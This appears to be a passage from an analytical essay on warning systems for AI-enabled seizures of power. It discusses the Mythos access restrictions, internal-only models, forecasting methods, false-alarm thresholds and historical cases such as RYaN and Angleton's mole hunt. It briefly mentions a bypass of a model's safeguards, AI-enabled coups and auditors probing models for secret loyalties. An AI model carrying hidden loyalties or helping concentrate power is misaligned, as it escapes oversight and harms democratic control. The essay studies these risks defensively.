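Some writers on AI-enabled coups see the Mythos case as evidence that the danger has grown, though they don't accuse Anthropic of wanting power. A model that finds and exploits flaws by itself reduces the number of skilled people needed to disable or hijack military systems. Project Glasswing helps defenders repair those systems first, but it let one private company decide who could prepare, without agreed criteria or democratic control. Forethought treats exclusive access as a risk factor whatever the motive, and offers no clear test for telling a responsible restricted release from a dangerous one. The Stimson Center thinks the restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less friendly companies could exploit the precedent.

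These arguments are about conditions, so they are good reasons to expect a future attempt to be easier, and perhaps to raise the starting estimate for every company and government with such a model. They provide almost no evidence about whether anyone was making an attempt in April 2026.

The government's conduct should be examined in the same way. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch both models off for every customer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could do what the government's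 demonstration had shown. The Stimson Center notes that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

The government could have issued that order out of concern about security, to put pressure on a difficult supplier, or to gain control over AI, so the order is weak evidence for any one of these motives. The government's later conduct would be more informative. If its motive was security, the government should hold other companies' models to the same standard and be willing to explain its technical findings to a court or a congressional committee, in secret if necessary.

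### What would an internal-only model mean?

Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer thought their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but colleagues hear the same rumours and arguments, so their accounts amount to far fewer than two dozen independent observations.

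Employees who support internal-only models out of caution could create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. The three explanations for the Mythos restriction predict different behaviour after such a decision:

- A cautious company would also limit its own use of the model, slow its training of stronger ones and let outsiders inspect its precautions.
- A company seeking commercial advantage would keep the model inside while that paid better than selling it, and would sell products made with it.
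- Leaders seeking exclusive power would keep training at full speed, reduce the number of people with access, avoid having their own use recorded and resist inspection. They would do so even when a release was safe and profitable.

Both companies' public positions lean towards caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it had already slowed its Astra model because of possible hacking risks. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delays to the training of a recent model. A costly delay is better evidence than a statement, because a company with any of the three motives could make the statement. If either company chooses internal-only use, that would justify asking for its access lists and usage records, but not accusing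 anyone.

### Does the method improve judgment?

Intelligence agencies adopted Heuer's method widely before anyone had tested it much. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups of 25. One group received half a day's training in the method and had to use it, while the other could use any approach. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. The correct answer was the second-largest tribe, with a probability of 46%.

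| Measure | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' sizes (the base rates) | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals differ because some analysts' answers did not allow every comparison. The method made analysts pay more attention to which clues mattered, but it did not make them more likely to be right. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested the method as people use it in practice. The analysts also neglected base rates, which is especially worrying for a warning system because attempts to seize power are rare and the method has no step for considering base rates.

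The same analysts gave a numerical probability for each tribe. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The trained group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained group. Chance could explain both differences between the groups. These results don't independently confirm those in the table, because they come from the same people.

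Earlier tests were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which the method reduced bias only among those with no experience of analysis. Another used nine groups of three students, and two more used 27 junior engineers. The method can still help analysts think of explanations. The tribe exercise supplied all four, but an analyst worried about a company may never think of the innocent ones, and a matrix with an empty column for caution is a useful reminder. However, analysts rate each piece of evidence on its own row, which encourages them to count a single security scare several times.

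### Averaging independent forecasts

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' answers more than the training did. Across both groups, the average error was 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the error to 15 points. For example, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 40% for three explanations would each fall by ten points. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut the error to nine points, a total reduction of 61%.

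Averaging the figures of two or three analysts gave most of the gain, so a small office could use the method. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so some of the gain only reflects extreme answers cancelling out. But averaging the analysts' figures also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares. If every Israeli analyst in 1973 had put the chance of war at 5% because of the conception, the average would also have been 5%. A warning office should therefore ask people with different politics and backgrounds, and collect their estimates before they discuss the case. A sensible procedure is to list the explanations in Heuer's matrix, group the evidence by common cause, and then have at least three people estimate the probabilities separately.

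### Writing the judgment

A written judgment needs a probability, a time window and a list of evidence that would lower the probability. For the invented country in month 24, it might read: "There is about a 17% chance, with a plausible range of 5% to 40%, that the leader's private office is now trying to put itself beyond the control of parliament and the courts. This estimate expires in three months. The probability would fall to about 1% if the auditor received the complete logs."

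The wording distinguishes an attempt under way from one that will succeed, which is less likely. The expiry date forces the office to review the case even if nothing dramatic happens. If the office also wants to predict a later step, such as the disqualification of opposition candidates, it should give that event its own probability and deadline so others can check the prediction.

Analysts need a firm instruction to name the evidence that would lower their estimate. The 25 analysts trained in Heuer's method were asked to list future signs that would support or contradict their conclusion, and 18 did so. Only 19 of the 68 signs they listed would have counted against it.

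## False alarms and the threshold for acting

A government can't ignore a 33% chance that somebody is trying to seize power, but in two out of three such cases the suspect is innocent. The people who run a warning system have to decide in advance how probable an attempt must be before they act. If they lower this threshold, they will miss fewer attempts but act on more false alarms.

### Two kinds of mistake

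Weather forecasters judge their warnings with a table of four outcomes, which *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) takes from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The table works equally well for warnings of attempts to seize power.

| | Attempt under way | No attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Missed warning | All clear |

Suppose an office scores 10,000 cases by how suspicious the evidence looks, and 200 of them involve a real attempt. The real attempts tend to score higher, but the scores overlap because some plotters are careful and some honest leaders behave oddly. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the results depend on the threshold as follows.

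| Score needed for a warning | Hits | Missed warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 90% |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 223 | 69% |
| High | 32 | 168 | 13 | 29% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so the office needs better evidence to reduce both. If the averages were three standard deviations apart, the medium threshold would still produce 223 false alarms, but the office would miss only 32 attempts instead of 100.

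American tornado forecasters face the same trade-off. They warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, and about three in four of their warnings are false. For every 100 tornadoes, there are roughly 70 hits, 30 missed tornadoes and 210 false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that forecasters have tried harder since 2012 to avoid false alarms. The share of warnings that are false has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes detected and the lead time.

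### The rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is under way, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the cost of an action that would certainly stop it. An office that acts pays *C* whether or not there is an attempt. An office that waits loses *L* with probability *p*, so its average loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which gives the rule:

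Act when *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a successful seizure of power would do 1,000 units of harm. The units can combine money, disruption and lost rights, because the threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the harm done by the response to the harm done by a seizure. An audit that does 5 units of harm is worth doing when the probability of a seizure is above 0.5%, and an emergency suspension of the government's AI systems that does 200 units is worth doing above 20%. The table compares both thresholds with the earlier estimates of 4.8% after one indication and 33% after two.

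| Probability of an attempt | Average loss from waiting | Audit (cost 5) | Suspension (cost 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 48 | Yes | No |
| 33% | 330 | Yes | Yes |

An office that orders audits at the 0.5% threshold should expect 199 out of 200 to find no attempt. It should say so beforehand, or critics will count all 199 as failures.

Few actions are certain to work. If an action stops an attempt with probability *e*, the threshold rises to *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*) because the expected benefit is smaller. A suspension that works half the time is worth doing only if the probability of an attempt is above 40%, so an estimate of 33% no longer justifies it. At 33%, the suspension would need at least a 61% chance of working. The audit needs only about a 10% chance of exposing the attempt in time, even if the probability of an attempt is 4.8%. An inspection of contracts and instructions could probably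 achieve that, but questioning a model about a secret loyalty might not, given how rarely Lamerton and Roger's auditors exposed one.

A small step can also show whether a drastic one is necessary. Suppose again that an auditor who asks for complete logs is refused in 80% of real attempts and 20% of innocent cases. A refusal raises the estimated probability of an attempt from 33% to 67%, and full access lowers it to 11%. The office would suspend the systems only after a refusal. Its average loss would be 152 units (5 from the audit, 80 from suspensions and 67 from attempts it failed to stop), compared with 200 if it suspended the systems immediately. The audit is therefore the better first move, provided an attempt can't succeed while the office waits for an answer.

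### The mobilisation of May 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt planned to attack in the middle of May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war anyway, in an operation called Blue-White. No attack came, but the government had called up some reservists "at great cost to the treasury", according to Gawrych's 1996 US Army study, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

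The episode made Zeira's reputation. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), an article in The Times of Israel, reports that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had kept calm, and that Dayan and Elazar were reluctant to challenge him afterwards. Gawrych calls this an important reason senior officers hardly questioned military intelligence when it again called war unlikely in the autumn. On the morning of 6 October, hours before the attack, Elazar asked for an immediate large-scale call-up and Dayan refused. According to The Jerusalem Post, Dayan doubted the Mossad's warning because earlier ones had been false alarms.

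One quiet month was weak evidence that Zeira had the better judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that Zeira had put the chance of peace in May at 95% and Elazar had put it at 70%. Both would have expected peace, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should have become only slightly more confident in Zeira's judgement, moving from 50% to about 58%.

It is also unclear whether the alarm was false. According to the Times of Israel article, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did intend to attack in May. He postponed the war because Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, wanted time to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. If so, Zeira was right for the wrong reasons. In a common Israeli account, Israel's own preparations deterred the attack.

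*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes that account, using the minutes of Israeli meetings and the memoirs of Egyptians involved in the planning. It argues that no attack was imminent in May, that Israeli leaders did not think one was, and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The leaders were worried because Libyan and Iraqi aircraft that could strike inside Israel had arrived in Egypt. Under "the conception", the theory that Egypt would not fight without such aircraft, their arrival made war possible. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the army did not do so when the time came.

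The minutes are strong evidence of what Israeli leaders thought, because nobody in those meetings knew what would happen in October. They are weaker evidence of Sadat's plans, and both sides rely partly on later recollection for those. If the parade explains the call-up, the cost of the call-up should not be counted as the cost of a false alarm. But leaders who remembered the spring as a false alarm would have reacted the same way in October whether or not it was one. When a warning comes to nothing, an office should therefore find out why before anyone credits the sceptics with being right.

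### Do repeated false alarms stop people responding?

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them with another. They showed less fear the second time. Embarrassment may add to the effect. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023) cites Breznitz for the finding that people who have acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. But less fear may not mean less action, since a less fearful official can still follow a procedure.

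Simmons and Sutter found a more serious effect outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

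Later studies found weaker or mixed effects. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. The actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they had sheltered or taken other precautions. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act. Another survey that Lim and colleagues review found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. A third found that both false alarms and missed warnings reduced trust in the National Weather Service, so an office can't protect its reputation by staying silent.

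These findings may not contradict each other. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties across the whole country, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's accounts of what they had done. In the surveyed counties, an average of 87% to 88% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. With so few counties that had accurate warnings for comparison, the survey could easily have missed an effect.

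How an office words its warnings also matters. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Each student saw the probability of the loss, a recommendation, both or neither. Recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one a student would normally make. Probabilities worked better when the best choice was a different one, partly because students lost faith in flat recommendations that turned out wrong. Giving students both captured most of the benefits.

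LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether participants followed the advice, but adding a probability made them more likely to follow it. Acting on a warning about power concentration nearly always means departing from routine, so the warning should state a probability as well as recommend a response.

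Mackie also concludes that one false alarm does not usually weaken people's response to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. In an earlier conference paper, "Deaf Ears" (2016), Mackie warns that officials may play down a danger or delay a warning for fear that people will stop listening.

This evidence applies only partly to politics. The students in Bolton and Katok's study made the same choice 100 times and had no reason to suspect the forecaster of supporting another party. A parliament might receive one warning in ten years, and half its members might distrust the source. One badly explained false alarm could hurt a political warning system more than dozens of false alarms hurt a tornado warning system.

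### What a false accusation costs

A false warning that somebody is trying to seize power can end an innocent person's career, while a false tornado warning may only send a family to the basement for an hour. An official who loses access to government systems for six months may never get the job back, even if investigators find nothing. If the case becomes public, the suspect and their family are also likely to receive threats. The office that issues warnings can limit this harm by describing decisions instead of people. For example, it can ask why the logs are incomplete without suggesting that anyone is plotting.

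Supporters of the accused leader may also dismiss every later warning, including warnings about the other side. Such distrust can last for decades, as it did in France after the false American claims about Iraq. A French insider quoted by Ikani said that American intelligence "was considered to be prone to political manipulation". In a divided country, a domestic warning office would begin with even less trust. It could keep some of that trust by publishing how often it had ordered audits of each party's governments and what the audits had found.

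Some of the measures that set off indicators also protect the public. If a company expects an investigation whenever it restricts a dangerous model, it has a reason to release the model too soon. A ministry might delay an automated defence against drones because putting it under a single office's command would set off an indicator. Thresholds should therefore let these organisations proceed without prompting an investigation if they add safeguards, such as logging everyone's use of a restricted model or requiring a second approval for any use of the drone defence against people.

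The response can be more dangerous than the suspected attempt. Leaders who want extra powers often say they need them to save the state from somebody else. South Korea's president, for example, cited "anti-state forces" when he declared martial law in December 2024. A warning office could supply the excuse. Suppose there is a probability *q* that an emergency response will itself lead to a permanent seizure of power. Acting then costs *C* + *q* × *L*, so even if the response would certainly stop the original attempt, the threshold becomes:

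*p* > *C* ÷ *L* + *q*

With a 5% chance of such an outcome, the threshold for the suspension rises from 20% to 25%. The extra term matters even more if the loss is enormous. If someone valued a permanent loss of freedom at a million units, the simple rule would justify the suspension above 0.02%. With *q* included, the threshold cannot fall below 5% however large the loss, so the size of the danger alone does not justify giving anyone unlimited powers.

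A false alarm can provoke a real attempt to seize power. If an office announces that one AI company is close to gaining unchallengeable power, a rival company or a foreign government may act first. The accused company may do the same if it expects the government to break it up, as in Forethought's scenario of a chief executive who controls a robotic industry. Private questions and reversible measures are less likely to cause this reaction than a public accusation, because they leave everyone time to respond peacefully.

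### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Ikani quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", since they give leaders time to avert or deter the threat. If parliament in the invented country had read the gazette notice in month 14 and returned control of the AI systems' instructions to the civil service board, the systems would never have targeted opposition donors, and the leader's supporters could have said that there had never been any danger.

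Mackie compares a sound warning to buying fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison is fair, but it would let a warning office count every year without an incident as a success. To prevent this, the office's forecasts need to include claims that can turn out to be wrong.

The office can make separate forecasts for action and inaction. For example, it might estimate a 30% chance that the government's systems will target an opposition party within a year if nobody intervenes, and a 3% chance if the civil service board regains control. Reviewers can check only one of these forecasts in any single case. Over many cases, they can compare each set of forecasts with what happened, but they need to account for the fact that governments probably intervene in the more worrying cases.

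The office can also predict facts that a successful intervention would leave unchanged, such as what an auditor will find. Reviewers can grade these predictions with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If the office gives an 80% chance that the auditor will find undisclosed instructions, it scores 0.04 if the auditor finds them and 0.64 if not. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so an office that averages above 0.25 over many predictions is giving its readers bad information.

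A shortage of auditors also makes it possible to test whether audits change behaviour. Suppose 40 agencies show the same weak warning sign and the auditors can visit only 20 this quarter. If they choose the 20 by lot, they can later compare the two groups to see whether the visits reduced unapproved changes to the agencies' AI systems. Coups are far too rare for this comparison to measure how many the audits prevented.

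Grading the analysis, its communication and the political response separately, as Ikani does, also helps, because none of the three grades depends on whether the event occurred. A warning fully succeeds only if leaders receive it while it is still useful, understand what it predicts, take it seriously and recognise that they are responsible for considering a response. Reviewers can check all of this from records made at the time. Historians were still arguing about May 1973 forty years later, so the office should also write down what it expects to happen if nobody acts, and why.

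### A graded set of responses

The rule for acting compares each response only with doing nothing, so an office with several possible responses should not simply take the strongest one that passes. A milder one may achieve nearly as much at lower cost. The table uses invented figures and keeps the loss at 1,000 units. The cost and chance of success listed for each response assume that the office also uses the milder ones above it.

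| Response | Cost | Chance of stopping an attempt | Better than nothing above | Best choice above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and preserve the records | 1 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Audit with full access | 5 | 50% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Require a second, independent approval for the AI systems' instructions | 20 | 60% | 3.3% | 15% |
| Stop the systems from taking on new tasks | 60 | 70% | 8.6% | 40% |
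| Suspend the systems and put officials in charge | 200 | 90% | 22% | 70% |

The last column comes from comparing each response with the one before it. Suspending the systems costs 140 units more than stopping new tasks and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 200 units if there is an attempt. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the probability of an attempt is above 140 ÷ 200, or 70%. At an estimate of 4.8%, the best choice is an audit. At 33%, it is the second approval, although a suspension would still be better than doing nothing. In month 24 of the invented case, the estimate was about 17%, high enough to require that an independent board approve the systems' instructions, including those the private office had already rewritten.

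Removing someone from office or prosecuting them does not belong in the table. These steps are hard to reverse and punish a particular person, so they require proof that satisfies a court, however high the office's estimate is.

The office should not always start with the mildest response, because it may take too long. According to Proctor, a warning should prompt distinct decisions and leave leaders enough time to make and carry them out. If an audit takes two months and the attempt could succeed in three weeks, the office has to begin with a faster measure, such as the second approval. Before a crisis, it should work out how long each response takes and compare that with the likely lead time of each indicator.

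On 5 October 1973, Elazar ordered a high alert and reinforcements for the Golan Heights, a partial response that shows both the value and the danger of such measures. Gawrych credits the reinforcements with saving the Golan from certain capture. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019) describes the measures as far from sufficient, partly because Elazar and Dayan had misjudged how well the regular army could hold out before the reserves arrived. Before choosing a mild measure, an office should ask whether it would be enough if the suspected attempt turned out to be real, and decide what new evidence would trigger the next measure.

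Each measure should also end automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the office can show that the evidence still justifies it. If the auditor receives the complete logs and finds nothing wrong, the restrictions should end sooner, and the office should publicly report that result.

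## How conspiratorial thinking corrupts the choice of indicators

The threshold for acting depends on a probability, which depends on the list of indicators. If the people who wrote the list were already sure of the plot, the probability will mostly reflect that belief. The Soviet Union ran a warning system with this fault for most of the 1980s, looking for signs of an attack that nobody was planning.

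### Operation RYaN

In May 1981, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and that the KGB and military intelligence would work together to detect it. The programme's name, RYaN, came from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fear had some basis. In the CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer (1997) points out that American ships and aircraft had been probing Soviet defences since February, and that Soviet leaders remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941.

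In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a permanent assignment to uncover American plans for a nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) describes the 20 tasks that came with it, which included checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

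The KGB relied heavily on the Stasi, East Germany's security service, which had better sources in West Germany. In 1984 it gave the Stasi its catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, which had grown to 292 indicators by 1986. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them at least partly. All five parts of the catalogue mixed strong and weak signs.

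| Area | A sign hard to explain without a crisis | A sign with many ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Political | NATO headquarters receives a request to use nuclear weapons | Many official cars are parked at the White House |
| Military | Nuclear weapons leave storage and go to combat units | Soldiers may not take leave |
| Intelligence services | Western embassies in the Soviet Union suddenly destroy their documents | Western police watch Soviet citizens more closely |
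| Civil defence | The US emergency agency moves to wartime working | Radio and television appeal for blood donors |
| Economy | Large companies move their headquarters into shelters | Banks change their credit terms for trade with socialist countries |

Some entries covered opposite events. American leaders set off one indicator if they suddenly cancelled a trip and another if they arrived unexpectedly in an allied capital. RYaN could also set off its own indicators, because it required Soviet officers to spy harder, and Western police would respond by following more of them.

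One contributor to *Forecasting Nuclear War* thinks the full catalogue makes RYaN look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter version did. It led observers, for example, to the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. But Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would mean an attack. The documents mention the danger of a false conclusion only in passing. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought the exercise "a burdensome waste of time" but carried out his orders.

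### How close did Able Archer come to war?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

A presidential advisory board that had access to secret American files and interviewed more than 75 officials thought the danger was real. Its 1990 report, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Helicopters had carried Soviet nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and from 4 to 10 November the Soviet side grounded all flights except intelligence missions. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones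 and Hoffman, 2021) added that fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against a matching one. The State Department later removed his account from an official history, and the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, republished it.

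Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, used archives from the former Soviet bloc and reached the opposite conclusion. The story that the exercise nearly caused a war comes largely from Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram he remembered. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and Soviet officials did not yet trust it. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, did not discuss the exercise at its next two meetings. Miles also reports that Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been unlikely if Soviet leaders had feared an attack.

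The two sides are partly describing different people. There is strong evidence that some Soviet air units prepared for nuclear war, but only weak evidence that the leadership considered starting one. CIA analysts acknowledged in a report on the National Security Archive's page that they did not know how far the fear was real and how far officials were using it. There is even less evidence that RYaN raised the alarm, since its reports from November 1983 have never come to light.

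### How a list goes wrong

In RYaN, the KGB first decided that the United States was planning an attack and then worked out what such an attack would look like. It didn't draw up a similar list for any country it trusted. Choosing indicators to fit a suspect is easier to do in domestic politics, and harder to notice. For example, an analyst who distrusts a president may decide that dinners with AI executives are an indicator because the president has just had one.

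Counting only the alarming signs makes a normal situation look threatening. Suppose the lights in a defence ministry burn late on 30% of nights in ordinary times and 40% during a crisis. After 100 ordinary days, an observer who writes down only the late nights will have 30 alarming entries. A colleague who also records the 70 dark nights will see that the rate is still the usual 30%.

An office can also keep adding indicators until one fires. If each indicator has a 1% chance of occurring innocently in a given month, and they are independent, a list of 14 will produce at least one false signal in 13% of months. A list of 226, the number the Stasi could cover, will do so in 90% of months. Even a conscientious official may well conclude after a quiet month that the list is missing something, and make it longer.

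The worst habit is to read missing evidence as concealment. Some entries in the KGB catalogue encouraged this. For example, the catalogue listed the possible closure of museums "under the pretext of repair work", so an observer who saw builders at a museum could count them as a sign of war.

### James Angleton's search for a mole

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. In 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoly Golitsyn, defected to the United States and said that the KGB had a spy inside the CIA. According to the CIA's *Agency People James Angleton Master Spy Hunter*, Golitsyn also predicted that another defector would come to discredit this information and protect the spy. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn. Angleton took this as a sign that Nosenko was a plant. The CIA kept Nosenko locked up for more than three years and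 later accepted that his defection was genuine.

*A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), which is based on classified CIA studies, describes Angleton's belief that the KGB had penetrated the CIA at a high level and was using what it learned to send false agents. On that theory, a Soviet official who offered help might be one of those agents, and a better offer would only mean a cleverer deception. The FBI joined the hunt for moles in November 1964 and left after five months, according to CF2R's *In His Defector He Trusted*, but the CIA continued until 1974. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* lists the people, including Angleton himself, whom colleagues or defectors named as possible Soviet agents, though nobody proved any of the allegations.

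This reasoning violates Bayes' rule, because contradiction and agreement cannot both raise the probability of a mole. Suppose a second defector would contradict Golitsyn 80% of the time if there was a mole and 50% of the time if there was not. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of a mole. Agreement has a ratio of 20 to 50, or 0.4, so it must count against one. Angleton could justifiably treat Nosenko's contradictions as evidence of a mole only if he would have treated agreement as evidence against one.

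*Cunning Passages Contrived Corridors*, a CIA article, warns that much of what people have written about Angleton is contradictory or impossible to check, so stories about his personality deserve caution. The damage from his mole hunt is better established. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) calls the hunt disastrous and describes the internal review that the CIA began in 1978.

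Real plotters hide evidence, so an analyst sometimes has to consider concealment. But a claim of concealment needs its own evidence, such as a deleted log or a refused audit. Failing to find a log of secret orders doesn't show that someone hid it, because there would also be no log to find if no secret orders were given.

### Experiments on seeing patterns

Psychologists have studied why people see plots in unrelated events. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments. In one, volunteers tried to work out a rule from feedback on their answers, but some received random feedback, so no rule could work. Everyone then looked at grainy pictures, half of which contained no object. Those who had received random feedback saw more objects in the empty pictures. In other experiments, people who had just recalled a time when they lacked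 control were more likely to see a conspiracy behind ambiguous events at work.

This result would matter for a warning office, whose staff work on dangers they cannot control, but later researchers had trouble replicating it. In a series of experiments with similar methods, van Elk and Lodder (2018) found that manipulating people's sense of personal control did not increase illusory pattern perception. Stojanov and Halberstadt's (2020) meta-analysis of experiments on control and conspiracy belief found little overall effect. The original result may have been a fluke, or the effect may be too small for these methods to detect reliably.

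The link between seeing patterns and believing in conspiracies has held up somewhat better. *Connecting the Dots* (Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2018) found that people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more likely to believe in conspiracy theories and the supernatural. The same was true of people who saw patterns in Jackson Pollock's chaotic paintings, but not of those who saw them in Victor Vasarely's orderly ones. These findings are modest correlations. An earlier paper, *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?* (Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit, 2015), found no link between seeing order in strings of two symbols and believing in conspiracies.

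In one of the 2018 experiments, Van Prooijen and colleagues told some participants to look for patterns. This instruction was indirectly linked to stronger conspiracy beliefs, through the patterns participants reported. Intelligence officers working on RYaN received much the same instruction. An office could ask half its reviewers to find the most ordinary explanation for each event, then compare their answers with those of the other half.

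### Jade Helm and martial law in Seoul

An office that is too afraid of conspiracy theories can miss a conspiracy. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's campaign chief, told reporters about dirty tricks in the campaign. Nixon's aides spread the story that she was unwell, but much of what she said turned out to be true. The CIA may have made a similar mistake after Angleton's mole hunt. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until 1994, and a common explanation for the slow search is that nobody wanted another mole hunt.

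In 2015 the US Army announced Jade Helm 15, a training exercise for about 1,200 troops across several southern states. A planning map labelled Texas "hostile", the usual label for territory assigned to the imaginary enemy. Rumours spread that the exercise was cover for martial law and that the government would hold prisoners in recently closed supermarkets. The governor of Texas ordered the State Guard to monitor the troops. The exercise ended in September as planned. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said in 2018 that Russian accounts had helped spread the panic.

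In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition politician in South Korea, warned that the government was preparing to declare martial law, and the president declared it on 3 December. At the time of the warning, the president had just nominated a close ally, the head of presidential security, as defence minister, and had spoken of "anti-state forces" in society. The president's office and the governing party dismissed the warning as a conspiracy theory. At his confirmation hearing in September, the nominee asked who would accept martial law in South Korea today and said he doubted that the army would obey.

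| | Texas, 2015 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | A map, closed shops and a public announcement | Allies in key posts, talk of internal enemies, and a private meeting between the nominee and three commanders |
| Steps the plan would need | Enough troops to control 27 million people, and the help of the police | A minister to propose martial law and commanders to enforce it |
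| How many were in place | None | Most of them |
| Precedent | No military takeover of a state in modern times | Military rule until the 1980s, and an army plan for martial law drafted in 2017 |
| Result | The exercise ended on schedule | Parliament voted to end martial law within three hours |

A careful analyst could have told these cases apart without predicting either result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst gave each case an initial 0.5% chance of involving a plot. The map and the closed shops would look the same with or without a plot, so they don't change the estimate. Plotters would seldom publish their troop movements months ahead, so the announcement might have a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the estimate for Texas to 0.1%. In South Korea, the appointments might have a ratio of 2, the president's language 1.5 and the private meeting 5, which together raise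 the estimate to about 7%.

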